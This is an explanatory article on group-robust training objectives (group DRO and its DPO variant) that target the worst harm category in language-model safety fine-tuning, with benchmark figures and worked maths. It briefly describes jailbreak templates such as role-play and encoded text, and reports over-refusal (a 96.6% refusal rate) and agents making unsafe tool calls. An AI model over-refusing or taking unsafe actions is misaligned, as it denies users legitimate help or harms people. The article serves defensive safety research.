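# Group-robust objectives for the worst harm category in safety fine-tuning

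## Why can a model that is safe on average still fail on one kind of harm?

Safety fine-tuning trains a large language model to refuse harmful requests or answer them harmlessly. Developers normally guide it by the model's average error over all the harmful prompts in the training set. A group-robust objective replaces that average with the error on whichever group of examples the model currently handles worst. In safety work the groups are usually kinds of harm, such as fraud, self-harm or cybercrime, and developers hope to avoid a model that performs badly on any one of them.

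A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which alone does little to make it decline a request for help with a crime. For safety fine-tuning, developers collect harmful prompts and pair them with safe answers. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common formats. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a harmful question and a safe answer, and training makes the safe answer more probable. Preference methods add an unsafe answer to the same question and train the model to favour the safe one. Developers often use the two in sequence. Meta's Llama 3, for example, went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, 2025). A third method is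 reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and an automatic judge scores them.

All three usually treat the examples as one pool. Training lowers the mean loss over that pool, where loss is the model's error on an example. This is average-loss training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimization (ERM).

### Sorting harms into categories

Noticing a weak spot requires a taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories with definitions. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the larger public examples. It has 265,000 question-and-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, and its 19 categories range from cybercrime, drugs and human trafficking to copyright and animal abuse. Each unsafe pair also has one of three severity levels. Minor harm is something a person can deal with alone, moderate harm requires help from a government or professional agency,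 and severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. Nearly three quarters of the unsafe pairs are rated moderate.

The harm categories overlap. One prompt in the dataset asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence, and its unsafe answer is labeled as privacy violation, economic crime and white-collar crime. Across the dataset, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, and Ji and colleagues report that their annotators did not always agree on where an item belonged. This hardly matters for ordinary training, but a method that gives every category its own loss needs a rule for which categories the bribery answer counts toward.

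Taxonomies also differ in how finely they divide harms. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) splits unsafe requests into 44 classes, while HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful test requests, has six. A coarse category's score is an average over finer categories, so which category is worst depends partly on how the taxonomy divides them.

### Refusals and safe actions

The most common measure is the refusal rate, the share of responses that decline the request. Evaluators compute it separately for harmful and harmless prompts, because a high rate is desirable only on harmful prompts. Refusing harmless ones is a fault called over-refusal. Xie and colleagues count a response as fulfilling the request if it gives substantial help, even if it opens with an apology, and count everything else as a refusal.

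A model can answer safely without refusing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The first run rewarded only safety. WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, classified 100% of the resulting model's responses as safe, but the model's refusal rate was 96.6%. The second run also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals. It produced Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, which had a safety rate of 98.1% and a refusal rate of 5.3%.

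An agent, a model that uses tools to send emails, run code or call other software, can do damage even when nothing it writes is objectionable. The natural measure of its safety is the safe action rate, the share of test runs in which it takes no unsafe action. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a testing framework for agents, reports the complement, the share of runs that contain an unsafe tool call.

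Such rates are easy to misread. In the tests of *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), the model Command-R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. Its overall rate was low partly because it rarely called a tool. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, avoids this problem by excluding runs in which the model refused or failed to act from the denominator. It also separately counts late refusals, where the agent raises a concern after the damage is done. Late refusals also matter for *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark with 11 harm categories and ten base behaviours in each. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), its refusal judge marks a run as refused if a refusal appears anywhere in it, even after several tool calls. The benchmark's main measure is therefore a separate harm score, from 0 to 1, for how much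 of the harmful task the agent completed.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose a model is tested on ten harm categories of equal size and fails on 1% of prompts in nine of them and 31% in the tenth. Its average failure rate is (9 × 1 + 31) / 10 = 4%. A second model that fails on 4% of prompts in every category has the same average. But the worst-category failure rate, the highest share of unsafe responses or actions in any one category, is 31% for the first model and 4% for the second.

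A weak category affects the average even less when it is smaller than the others. If it supplies only one prompt in fifty, the first model's average failure rate drops to 1.6%, and halving the failures in that category would lower the average only to about 1.3%. The same is true in training. The mean loss over the pool is the sum of the category losses, each weighted by that category's share of the examples, so a rare category has little effect on the model's parameters even when the model does very badly on it.

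The worst-category rate is also flawed, because it is noisy. If all ten categories have a true failure rate of 4% and the test contains 30 prompts for each, the chance that at least one category shows a failure rate of 10% or more by luck alone is about 71%. A single bad category in a small test is a reason to collect more prompts before drawing conclusions.

### How uneven are tested models?

Most of the recent evidence suggests that models' safety is quite uneven across categories of harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives unsafe-response rates, before any attack, of 1.56% for violent crimes and 20.31% for sexual content. Under jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards, the range across categories narrowed to 14.78%–22.66%, mostly because the strong categories got worse. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found a similar pattern in assistants that take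 spoken input. Muse Spark 1.2 had a low overall unsafe rate but was disproportionately weak on psychological harm. Frontier models are also uneven. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), none of the three Claude models was the most robust in every category.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a model after dedicated safety training. It tested Qwen3-4B-SafeRL to measure how much computation an attacker needs to make it comply with harmful requests. The researchers took 200 such requests from HarmBench, in six categories, and wrapped each in randomly chosen templates, such as role-play framings or encoded text, with up to ten tries per request. Another language model judged the answers. They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds and recorded how much computation the attack had used when half the requests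 had succeeded.

Overall, safety training raised that cost modestly, from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations per request. Between categories of the safety-trained model the cost varied about fivefold. Harassment and bullying was the most expensive to break and cybercrime the cheapest. In cybercrime and illegal activities an attacker even got more success per unit of computation from the safety-trained model than from the original. (The paper is inconsistent about a further category: its text names chemical and biological weapons, a figure caption misinformation.)

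Ehghaghi and colleagues think the likely reason is skewed training data, with some harms getting over three times the coverage of others. Their evidence is weak because it comes from Xie and colleagues, who counted examples in ten existing benchmark datasets, which developers use for testing. System intrusion was over-represented in those datasets, so low coverage doesn't easily explain why cybercrime is the weakest category. The training prompts for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL came from WildJailbreak, which covers 13 risk categories according to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). A count by category of the prompts actually used would be much better evidence.

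The number of training prompts in a category could differ a good deal from the number originally collected, because the Qwen developers sampled eight answers to each prompt and discarded every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This removed prompts on which the original model always failed. A category made up mostly of such prompts could end up with few for training even if it began with many, though nobody has shown that this happened to cybercrime.

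Taraghi and colleagues tested four open models on 330 harmful prompts, 30 in each of 11 categories, before and after fine-tuning them on harmless conversations. Llama 3 began with a safety score of 93.94 out of 100 but scored only 66.67 on tailored financial advice, so that one category produced ten of its twenty unsafe answers. After fine-tuning, safety fell by an average of 2.58 points across 235 model variants, which was not statistically significant. But scores changed significantly in five categories. The malware score improved, while the scores for fraud, privacy violation, child abuse content and adult content fell, and the last two had been among the safest categories at the start. These results show that an average can hide damage to existing safeguards, but they do not show what safety fine-tuning itself does, because the fine-tuning data contained no safety lessons.

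Ordinary training does not always leave a harm category unprotected. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), plain supervised fine-tuning of models that locate objects in images raised refusal of harmful requests in every category. The lowest refusal rates were near 86%, and most were above 95%. All of these measurements are grouped by harm category, which is the right grouping, but none compares average-loss training with a group-robust alternative.

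### Why one category lags

A model can be weak on one category of harm because its safety data has few examples of it. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports such a case in a guard model (a classifier that screens prompts and answers) rather than a chat model. A repair method cut the overall attack success rate from 17.1% to 3.6% but raised the rate for physical harm from zero to 10%. The paper attributes this increase to the safety examples used for the repair, which included too few physical-harm prompts.

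Some categories may be harder because their prompts look more like legitimate requests. A question about malware, for example, can come from a criminal or from someone defending against one. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), crimes and illegal activities was the most easily broken top-level category for all seven models under one attack, although the rates ranged from 0.3% to 25.9%. Taraghi and colleagues found financial advice weakest in three of their four models, despite the models' different safety training. This agreement suggests that the cause lies in the categories themselves, but only weakly, because models from different developers may share the same gaps in their data or reflect the same policy. Xie and colleagues found that most models answer requests for legal advice while nearly all refuse harassment. A developer may well consider legal advice acceptable, in which case a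 benchmark's failure scores for those answers reflect a disagreement about rules.

The remaining cause is bad data. Wrong target answers or safety labels in a category teach the model the wrong behaviour there. This is hard to distinguish from scarcity by looking at results. When Zhang and colleagues retrained deliberately corrupted models on safety data, which categories were strong or weak depended more on the dataset than on the model or training method. They had sampled their datasets to balance the categories, so the number of examples in each category probably doesn't fully explain the differences, though one dataset covered fewer categories than the other.

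Reweighting makes a weak category count for more in each training update, and how much this helps depends on which of these causes is at work. It helps most when examples are scarce. A few hundred good examples on self-harm have little influence among tens of thousands on fraud, and a higher weight can increase it. But weighting adds no variety, and a model may memorize a handful of prompts without learning the category. When a category is hard, extra weight helps only if the model can still improve on it. If the loss on that category has already stopped falling, extra weight reduces the influence of the other categories for little gain. When the data is bad, extra weight makes the model learn the errors more strongly.

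### The choice of objective

Let L₁ to Lₖ be the average losses in k harm categories, and let p₁ to pₖ be the categories' shares of the training data. Average-loss training minimizes p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₖLₖ. Group-robust training minimizes the largest of L₁, …, Lₖ, regardless of the categories' shares. Its standard form is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO.

Average loss and worst-category loss can rank the same models differently. The model described earlier fails on 1% of prompts in nine categories and 31% in the tenth. If a different training run gave 3% in the nine and 15% in the tenth, the average failure rate would rise from 4% to 4.2%, but the worst category's rate would fall by about half. If losses track these failure rates, average-loss training favors the first model and the worst-category objective favors the second. Minimizing the average prevents more failures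 in total, provided that the training mix resembles the requests users will send. The argument for the worst-category objective is that misuse does not arrive as a balanced sample. When someone wants help with a cyberattack, the failure rate that matters is the one on cybercrime, and a low rate on harassment does not protect the victim.

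## How does group DRO train on the worst category?

Group DRO looks for the model parameters, written θ, that make the largest of the category losses L₁ to Lₖ as small as possible:

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ],

where g runs over the categories. Nothing in the formula is specific to safety. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, applies it to reasoning problems, with levels of difficulty as the groups.

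The most direct way to train on this objective is to compute every category's loss, take a training step on the worst category alone, and repeat. Recomputing all the losses before each step is slow with a large model, and training can jump back and forth between two categories that are nearly tied. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings. They instead gave each group a weight that changes gradually, and a lot of later work uses their algorithm.

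### A game over category weights

Give each category a weight q_g, with no weight negative and all of them summing to one, and consider the weighted loss q₁L₁ + … + qₖLₖ. A weighted average can never exceed its largest member, and it equals that member when all the weight sits there. With losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, equal weights give 0.53, splitting the weight between the last two gives 0.7, and only putting everything on the last gives 1.0. The largest category loss is therefore the same number as the largest weighted loss that any choice of q can produce, and the objective becomes

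min over θ of [ max over q of q₁L₁(θ) + … + qₖLₖ(θ) ].

Group DRO is a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the model to lower the weighted loss and an adversary chooses the category weights to raise it. The adversary is only a way of describing the computation, but the description is useful because methods for solving such games already exist.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, solve the game in full rounds. In each round, a "learner" trains the best possible model for the current weights, and then a "regulator" raises the weights of the groups on which that model did badly. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the method comes within ε of the best achievable worst-group loss after ln k / (2ε²) rounds. For ten categories and ε = 0.05, that is about 460 complete training runs, which is practical for linear regression but not for a language model. Sagawa and colleagues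 instead alternate between the two players after every small step, so the whole game fits inside one training run.

### The training loop

The algorithm begins with an initial model and initial weights, and it has two step sizes, η_q for the weights and η_θ for the model. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) set out each iteration in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*:

1. Draw a category g at random, giving every category the same chance.
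2. Draw a training example from that category and compute the model's loss ℓ on it.
3. Multiply the category's weight q_g by exp(η_q × ℓ), leaving the other weights alone.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Change the model's parameters by −η_θ × q_g × ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

Steps 3 and 4 are the exponentiated gradient update. The weighted loss rises by L_g for each unit of weight added to category g, so an adversary using gradient ascent should add weight in proportion to loss. The exponential keeps every weight positive. Step 5 is ordinary gradient descent, except that q_g scales the step.

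Drawing categories with equal probability matters because sampling from the whole pool would make a category's influence depend on its frequency as well as its weight. A category with 60% of the data and a weight of 0.2 would then have 20 times the influence of one with 1% of the data and a weight of 0.6.

Developers train on batches of examples rather than one at a time. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, describes the batch version. The developer averages the loss within each group in the batch, updates every group's weight from its average, and takes one model step on the weighted sum. Averaging within groups removes the double counting, but it requires examples of each group. A batch of 32 leaves at least 12 of the 44 SORRY-Bench classes without an example, so a developer with a fine-grained taxonomy needs larger batches or a rule for the missing categories.

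The extra bookkeeping adds little running time, because computing losses and gradients takes nearly all the time in both group DRO and ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues measured a difference of less than 5% between the two. Group DRO needs category labels for the training data but not for the requests users later send.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.2 on fraud, 0.4 on self-harm and 1.0 on cybercrime. The weights start equal and η_q is 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, each update covers all three categories, as in the batch version, and the losses stay fixed.

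| Category | Loss | Multiplier | Weight at start | After one update | After ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.2 | exp(0.1) = 1.105 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Self-harm | 0.4 | exp(0.2) = 1.221 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Cybercrime | 1.0 | exp(0.5) = 1.649 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.94 |

The starting weights are equal, so each new weight is the category's multiplier divided by the sum of the multipliers, 3.975. The weighted loss rises from 0.53 to 0.59 after one update. After ten, the model is training almost entirely on cybercrime, and the weighted loss is 0.96, close to the largest category loss of 1.0.

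Only differences between losses affect the weights. Adding 5 to all three losses would multiply every weight by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. The step size η_q controls how quickly the weights change. Ten updates at η_q = 0.05 would produce the same weights as one update at 0.5.

In real training the losses change, and the weights adjust with a delay. Suppose that after the ten updates the model has improved on cybercrime to a loss of 0.3, while self-harm is still at 0.4. Self-harm is now the worst category, but cybercrime has 20 times its weight. Because the losses differ by only 0.1, that ratio shrinks by about 5% per update, and self-harm needs 60 updates to reach the same weight. This delay is one reason category weights can swing during training.

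The version that draws a single example is noisier. If the first draw is a fraud example, fraud's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.36 even though fraud is the easiest category, because any positive loss increases the weight of the category drawn. Over many draws, the categories with higher losses still gain more.

### What the solution guarantees

At a solution of the game, neither player can gain by changing its choice. If a category had positive weight but a loss below the maximum, the adversary could raise the weighted loss by moving that weight to a worse category. So every category with positive weight must have the maximum loss, while categories with zero weight can have lower losses. For example, self-harm and cybercrime might share the weight and each have a loss of 0.35, while fraud has no weight and a loss of 0.1.

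Group DRO therefore does not aim to equalize loss across categories. Diana and colleagues show that every group does at least as well under the minimax solution as under one that forces equal error rates. In the example, equalizing would raise the loss on fraud from 0.1 to 0.35 without lowering the loss on the other two categories.

The solution also bounds the average loss when the mix of requests is unknown. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) treats each set of weights as a possible mix of groups at deployment. If no category's loss exceeds 0.35, the average loss can't exceed 0.35 under any mix, including one in which every request concerns cybercrime. Average-loss training gives no such bound because it fits the mix in the training data. The guarantee covers changes in how often each category occurs, but it doesn't cover changes within a category.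 For example, a cybercrime request that an attacker rewrites as a poem in another language falls outside the distribution on which L_g was measured.

Models with the same worst-category loss can still differ a lot in average loss. To address this, Diana and colleagues minimize the average loss while keeping every group's loss at or below a ceiling γ. They point out that raising the ceiling slightly sometimes reduces overall error a lot. This formulation may be more natural for a safety team because it resembles a release requirement.

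The maximum is also sensitive to a single outlier group. If training cannot bring the cybercrime loss below 0.8, the objective has the same value whether the fraud loss is 0.1 or 0.7. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, propose minimizing the average loss of the several worst groups instead, so that one group whose loss cannot be reduced further does not get all the weight.

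Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm's expected error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. In their analysis, the number of examples required grows roughly with the square of the number of groups. Zhang, Bai and colleagues reduced this to roughly linear growth, which makes the bound 19 times smaller for a 19-category taxonomy. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) gives a lower bound that is also linear in the number of groups, so little room for improvement remains.

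These proofs assume that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training can get stuck, but neural network losses are not convex. Sagawa and colleagues' result also applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, whereas developers normally keep the final or best-scoring model. The case for using group DRO on a language model therefore has to come from experiments.

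### Fixed weights

Inverse-frequency weighting is a much simpler remedy for rare categories. It weights each example by one over the size of its category, so every category contributes equally to the loss. Drawing categories with equal probability has the same effect on average. Inverse-frequency weighting needs no adversary or second step size, and its weights stay fixed throughout training.

Inverse-frequency weights correct for a category's size but not for its difficulty. If fraud, self-harm and cybercrime had the same number of examples, each would keep a weight of one third for the whole run, however badly the model did on cybercrime. If fraud were both the rarest and the easiest category, the weights would shift training toward fraud, which needed it least.

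Better fixed weights could in principle replace group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, some fixed weighting always has the group DRO solution among its minimizers. But finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first.

Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. Suppose training can produce only three models. On two categories, model A has losses of 0 and 1, model B has losses of 1 and 0, and model C has a loss of 0.6 on both. Model C has the best worst-category loss. But under any fixed weights, either A or B has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, compared with 0.6 for C, so minimizing the weighted loss never selects C. Sagawa and colleagues construct a similar case with a continuous parameter, in which group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

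Diana and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing randomized models. Flipping a coin between A and B for each request gives an expected loss of 0.5 on both categories, which is better than C. Their algorithm returns a random choice among the models from all its rounds, but few developers would want to deploy a chatbot that way.

### The 2019 experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three classification tasks, none of them about harm. Their groups came from misleading correlations in the data:

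- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water, and the smallest of the four groups has 56 waterbirds on land out of 4,795 images.
- CelebA asks whether a celebrity has blond hair. Blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, so the smallest of the six groups, with 1,521 of 206,175 examples, has sentences that contain such a word but do follow.

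The image models were versions of ResNet50 and the language model was BERT. Both were standard at the time but are tiny compared with current models. The table gives percent accuracy on the worst group in the test data.

| Training regime | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | Average loss | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
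| Stopped early | Average loss | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |
| Best settings for each method | Average loss | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| | Inverse-frequency | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but did nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI. By the end of training, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. When every group's training loss is near zero, the gradients are too, so the group weights make little difference. The failures appear only on new examples, because the model has memorized the rare group's training examples instead of learning how to handle the group.

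Regularization, which means any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, made group DRO more effective. One technique was early stopping, which cut training from 50 or 300 epochs (passes through the data) to one for the image models, and from 20 to 3 for BERT. The other was a much stronger penalty on large parameter values. With this penalty on CelebA, the average-loss model reached 40.4% training accuracy and 37.8% test accuracy on its worst group, while the group DRO model reached 93.4% and 86.7%. When a model can't fit every example, the objective determines which ones it fits poorly. The stronger penalty did not help BERT, so only early stopping worked for the one language task.

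The early-stopping rows exaggerate the benefit on images, because stopping after one epoch badly damaged the average-loss models. The last three rows are a fairer comparison, since Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately. In those rows, group DRO still beat average-loss training in worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was lower by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

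Inverse-frequency weighting got most of the gain on the image tasks but fell below average-loss training on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues think it overemphasized the rare group, driving training error there very low at the expense of others. Balancing did better in later results. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists balanced sampling at 69.6% on MultiNLI, still well below group DRO, but at 72.0% on CivilComments, compared with 70.0% for group DRO, a gap within the margin of error. The group DRO figures for the three older tasks are identical to those from 2019, so this is partly a collection of published results. CivilComments, which is used to train models to classify online comments as toxic or not, is the closest of these datasets to safety work. *ProME* (2026) describes its usual 16 groups as combinations of the toxicity label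 with the identities a comment mentions. These groups are not harm categories, but the result suggests that simple balancing may be hard to beat.

### Adjusting for category size

Even with regularization, accuracy drops more from training to test data in small groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, it dropped by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. If training stops when the two groups have equal training loss, the model will still do worse on new examples from the smaller one.

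Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term to each group's loss. The model minimizes the largest value of

L_g + C / √n_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 2, a category of 100 examples gets an extra 0.2 and one of 10,000 gets 0.02. If both have a training loss of 0.3, the adjusted losses are 0.50 and 0.32, and the smaller category keeps gaining weight.

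The square root comes from statistical theory. For example, Diana and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training and test error that shrinks at nearly this rate as a group grows, so the bound for the worst-group error depends mostly on the smallest group. The adjustment matters mainly for groups with tens or hundreds of examples. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) lists one MultiNLI group with 67,376 training examples and another with 1,521. Setting C to 1 would add only 0.004 for the first group and 0.026 for the second.

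On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point. Setting C too high overcorrects. At C = 4, the model improved on the small Waterbirds groups but got worse on the large ones.

The count n_g could be misleading for harm categories, because 500 paraphrases of one malware request count as 500 examples but teach the model little more than a handful would. The adjustment C/√n_g also does not help a model that has already memorized its training data. It does not depend on the model's parameters, so it changes the group weights but adds nothing to the gradients, and reweighting gradients that are already zero has no effect.

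### Memorization and small safety datasets

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, turned the observation about memorization into a theorem. Their simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights determine which combination, but the parameters always stay in the space those inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits every example perfectly. Any method that drives the training loss to zero must therefore end at that point, and the weights affect only the path it takes to get there.

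They illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, inverse-frequency weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. A weak penalty on the parameters did not change this, but with a penalty strong enough to keep the training loss above zero, the three methods produced different models. Zhai and colleagues prove similar results for extremely wide neural networks, and *Contextures* (2025) restates the conclusion that reweighting cannot improve on average-loss training under these conditions.

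The theorems require a linear or very wide model, very long training and, in the main results, weights that settle at positive values. Fine-tuning a language model for two or three epochs meets few of these conditions, and the gain on Waterbirds under standard training suggests that real networks don't follow the theorem exactly. Zhai and colleagues respond that early stopping doesn't always solve the problem either, citing benchmarks in which robust methods failed to beat average-loss training even with it.

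Safety fine-tuning datasets are small enough that memorization is a concern. AgentAlign, a dataset for training agents to refuse harmful tasks, has 4,956 harmful examples according to *SafeHarbor* (2026), which would be about 500 per category if they were spread evenly over ten categories. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on worked solutions to reasoning problems. After 16 epochs, the models predicted nearly every token of the training answers correctly, whether they were trained on 200 examples or 3,200.

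Sixteen epochs is more than most developers would use, but balancing the categories can produce that much repetition in a small one. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 examples, with 550 in each of nine categories and 50 in the tenth. If training draws every category equally often, each example from the large categories appears about once in 5,000 draws, and each of the 50 appears about ten times. After two such passes, each of the 50 has appeared about 20 times. The loss on the rare category may then approach zero, and group DRO will shift its weight to other categories because the weights depend only on training loss, even though the model may still fail on new requests. Stock refusals could make this worse, because if every target answer has nearly the same wording, the loss can become small in all categories before the model has learned which requests call for a refusal.

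Memorization can accompany better results on new problems, as it did in the experiments of Kopiczko and colleagues. With the number of updates held constant, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39% on difficult reasoning tests after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, against 17% after one epoch on 51,200. But these are averages, and the image and language models of 2019 also did well on average after memorizing their data. More repetition eventually hurt the smallest model, which peaked at 29.1% after 8 epochs and fell to 12.4% by 128. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a subtler kind of damage, in which long training left test accuracy above 70% while the model assigned less and less probability to the reference answers to test questions. None of these experiments measured a worst group or used safety data, so they don't show how repetition affects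 a rare harm category.

To stop training before memorization sets in, a developer has to know when that is. Sagawa and colleagues chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on separate validation data, and they re-divided MultiNLI to have enough examples for this. Its smallest group had 613. Safety test sets have far fewer examples per category. The sizes in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) work out to an average of 10 prompts per category in SORRY-Bench and 50 in BeaverTails-Eval, another common set of unsafe prompts. With 10 prompts, a single changed answer moves a category's failure rate by 10 percentage points.

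Holding back more examples for validation leaves fewer for training, so it is usually better to write new ones, though not many are needed. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), which does use harm categories, found that a small set of safety examples balanced across categories and types of response worked well during fine-tuning, while adding more brought diminishing safety gains and more refusals of harmless requests. It did not test group DRO. By the C/√n rule, expanding a category from 50 varied examples to 200 should roughly halve the gap between its training and test loss.

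## How is the worst category built into preference optimization?

Group DRO only needs a loss for each category, so it also works with preference pairs. A developer can compute the preference loss for each category and minimize the largest one. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They tested it on survey answers grouped by country, and a 2026 extension called TPO used clusters of emotional social media posts. Cat-DPO, the only method here with results on harm categories, replaces the maximum with a separate safety margin for each category.

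### The DPO loss

DPO starts from a model of how people choose between answers. Suppose every answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good it is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge prefers answer y_w to answer y_l with probability

σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Older methods fit a reward model to such choices. They then use reinforcement learning to find a language model π that earns high reward without moving far from a reference model π_ref, which is normally the model as it stood before preference training. A constant β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution, and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the trained model:

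r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

The term Z(x) is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. The remaining difference is βh, where

h = log [ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − log [ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ].

The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. DPO minimizes the average of −log σ(βh) over all pairs. Before training, h is zero and each pair's loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.13 at h = 20 and 2.13 at h = −20.

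### From the average to the maximum

Let L_g be the average DPO loss over the pairs in category g. Group-robust DPO, or GR-DPO, minimizes

max over g of L_g(π), where L_g(π) = average over pairs in g of −log σ(βh).

Ramesh and colleagues call the wider method GRPO, an abbreviation that now usually refers to an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm. The game over category weights q and the exponentiated gradient update come from group DRO.

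For one pair, the update to the model is proportional to

q_g × σ(−βh) × [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ].

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−βh) is part of ordinary DPO. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 once βh reaches 2, so DPO already gives more weight to pairs the model has not yet learned, whatever their category. GR-DPO multiplies this factor by a weight based on the whole category's losses over past updates.

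Ramesh and colleagues put the maximum in the step that fits rewards to choices, but they show that putting it in the step that optimizes the model against those rewards leads to the same loss. The best model for that second step has the best distribution of answers for each prompt separately, so it is optimal for every group at once. This idealized problem has no trade-off between groups, but a real model has limited capacity and limited data, so improving it in one category can make it worse in another.

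This argument relies on the prompt including the group's name, as it does in their setup. People in two countries may give opposite answers to the same question, and the model can't satisfy both without knowing which country is meant. Harm categories rarely conflict in that way, since a malware request should get the same answer however an annotator categorizes it. A developer can therefore use category labels to compute the losses but leave them out of the prompts. They have to be left out anyway, because users don't label their requests.

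### Correcting for group size

The algorithm in the previous section draws every category equally often. Ramesh and colleagues instead draw pairs from the whole pool, so each category comes up in proportion to its size. To correct for this, they multiply both the loss in the weight update and the gradient in the model update by N/N_g, where N is the number of pairs in the dataset and N_g is the number in category g.

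If a dataset has 10,000 pairs, with 6,000 on fraud and 100 on self-harm, fraud comes up 60 times as often as self-harm. But each fraud pair counts 1.67 times and each self-harm pair counts 100 times, so on average the two effects cancel and a category's weight responds to its loss rather than its size. Without this correction, the weight on self-harm would grow 60 times more slowly than the weight on fraud at the same loss.

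However, individual updates can vary widely around the average. With a weight step size of 0.05 and a loss of 0.69, one fraud pair multiplies its category's weight by 1.06 before rescaling, while one self-harm pair multiplies its category's weight by about 32. Ramesh and colleagues describe this scheme as the most numerically stable of those they studied, but a developer with a very rare harm category would need a small step size or large batches.

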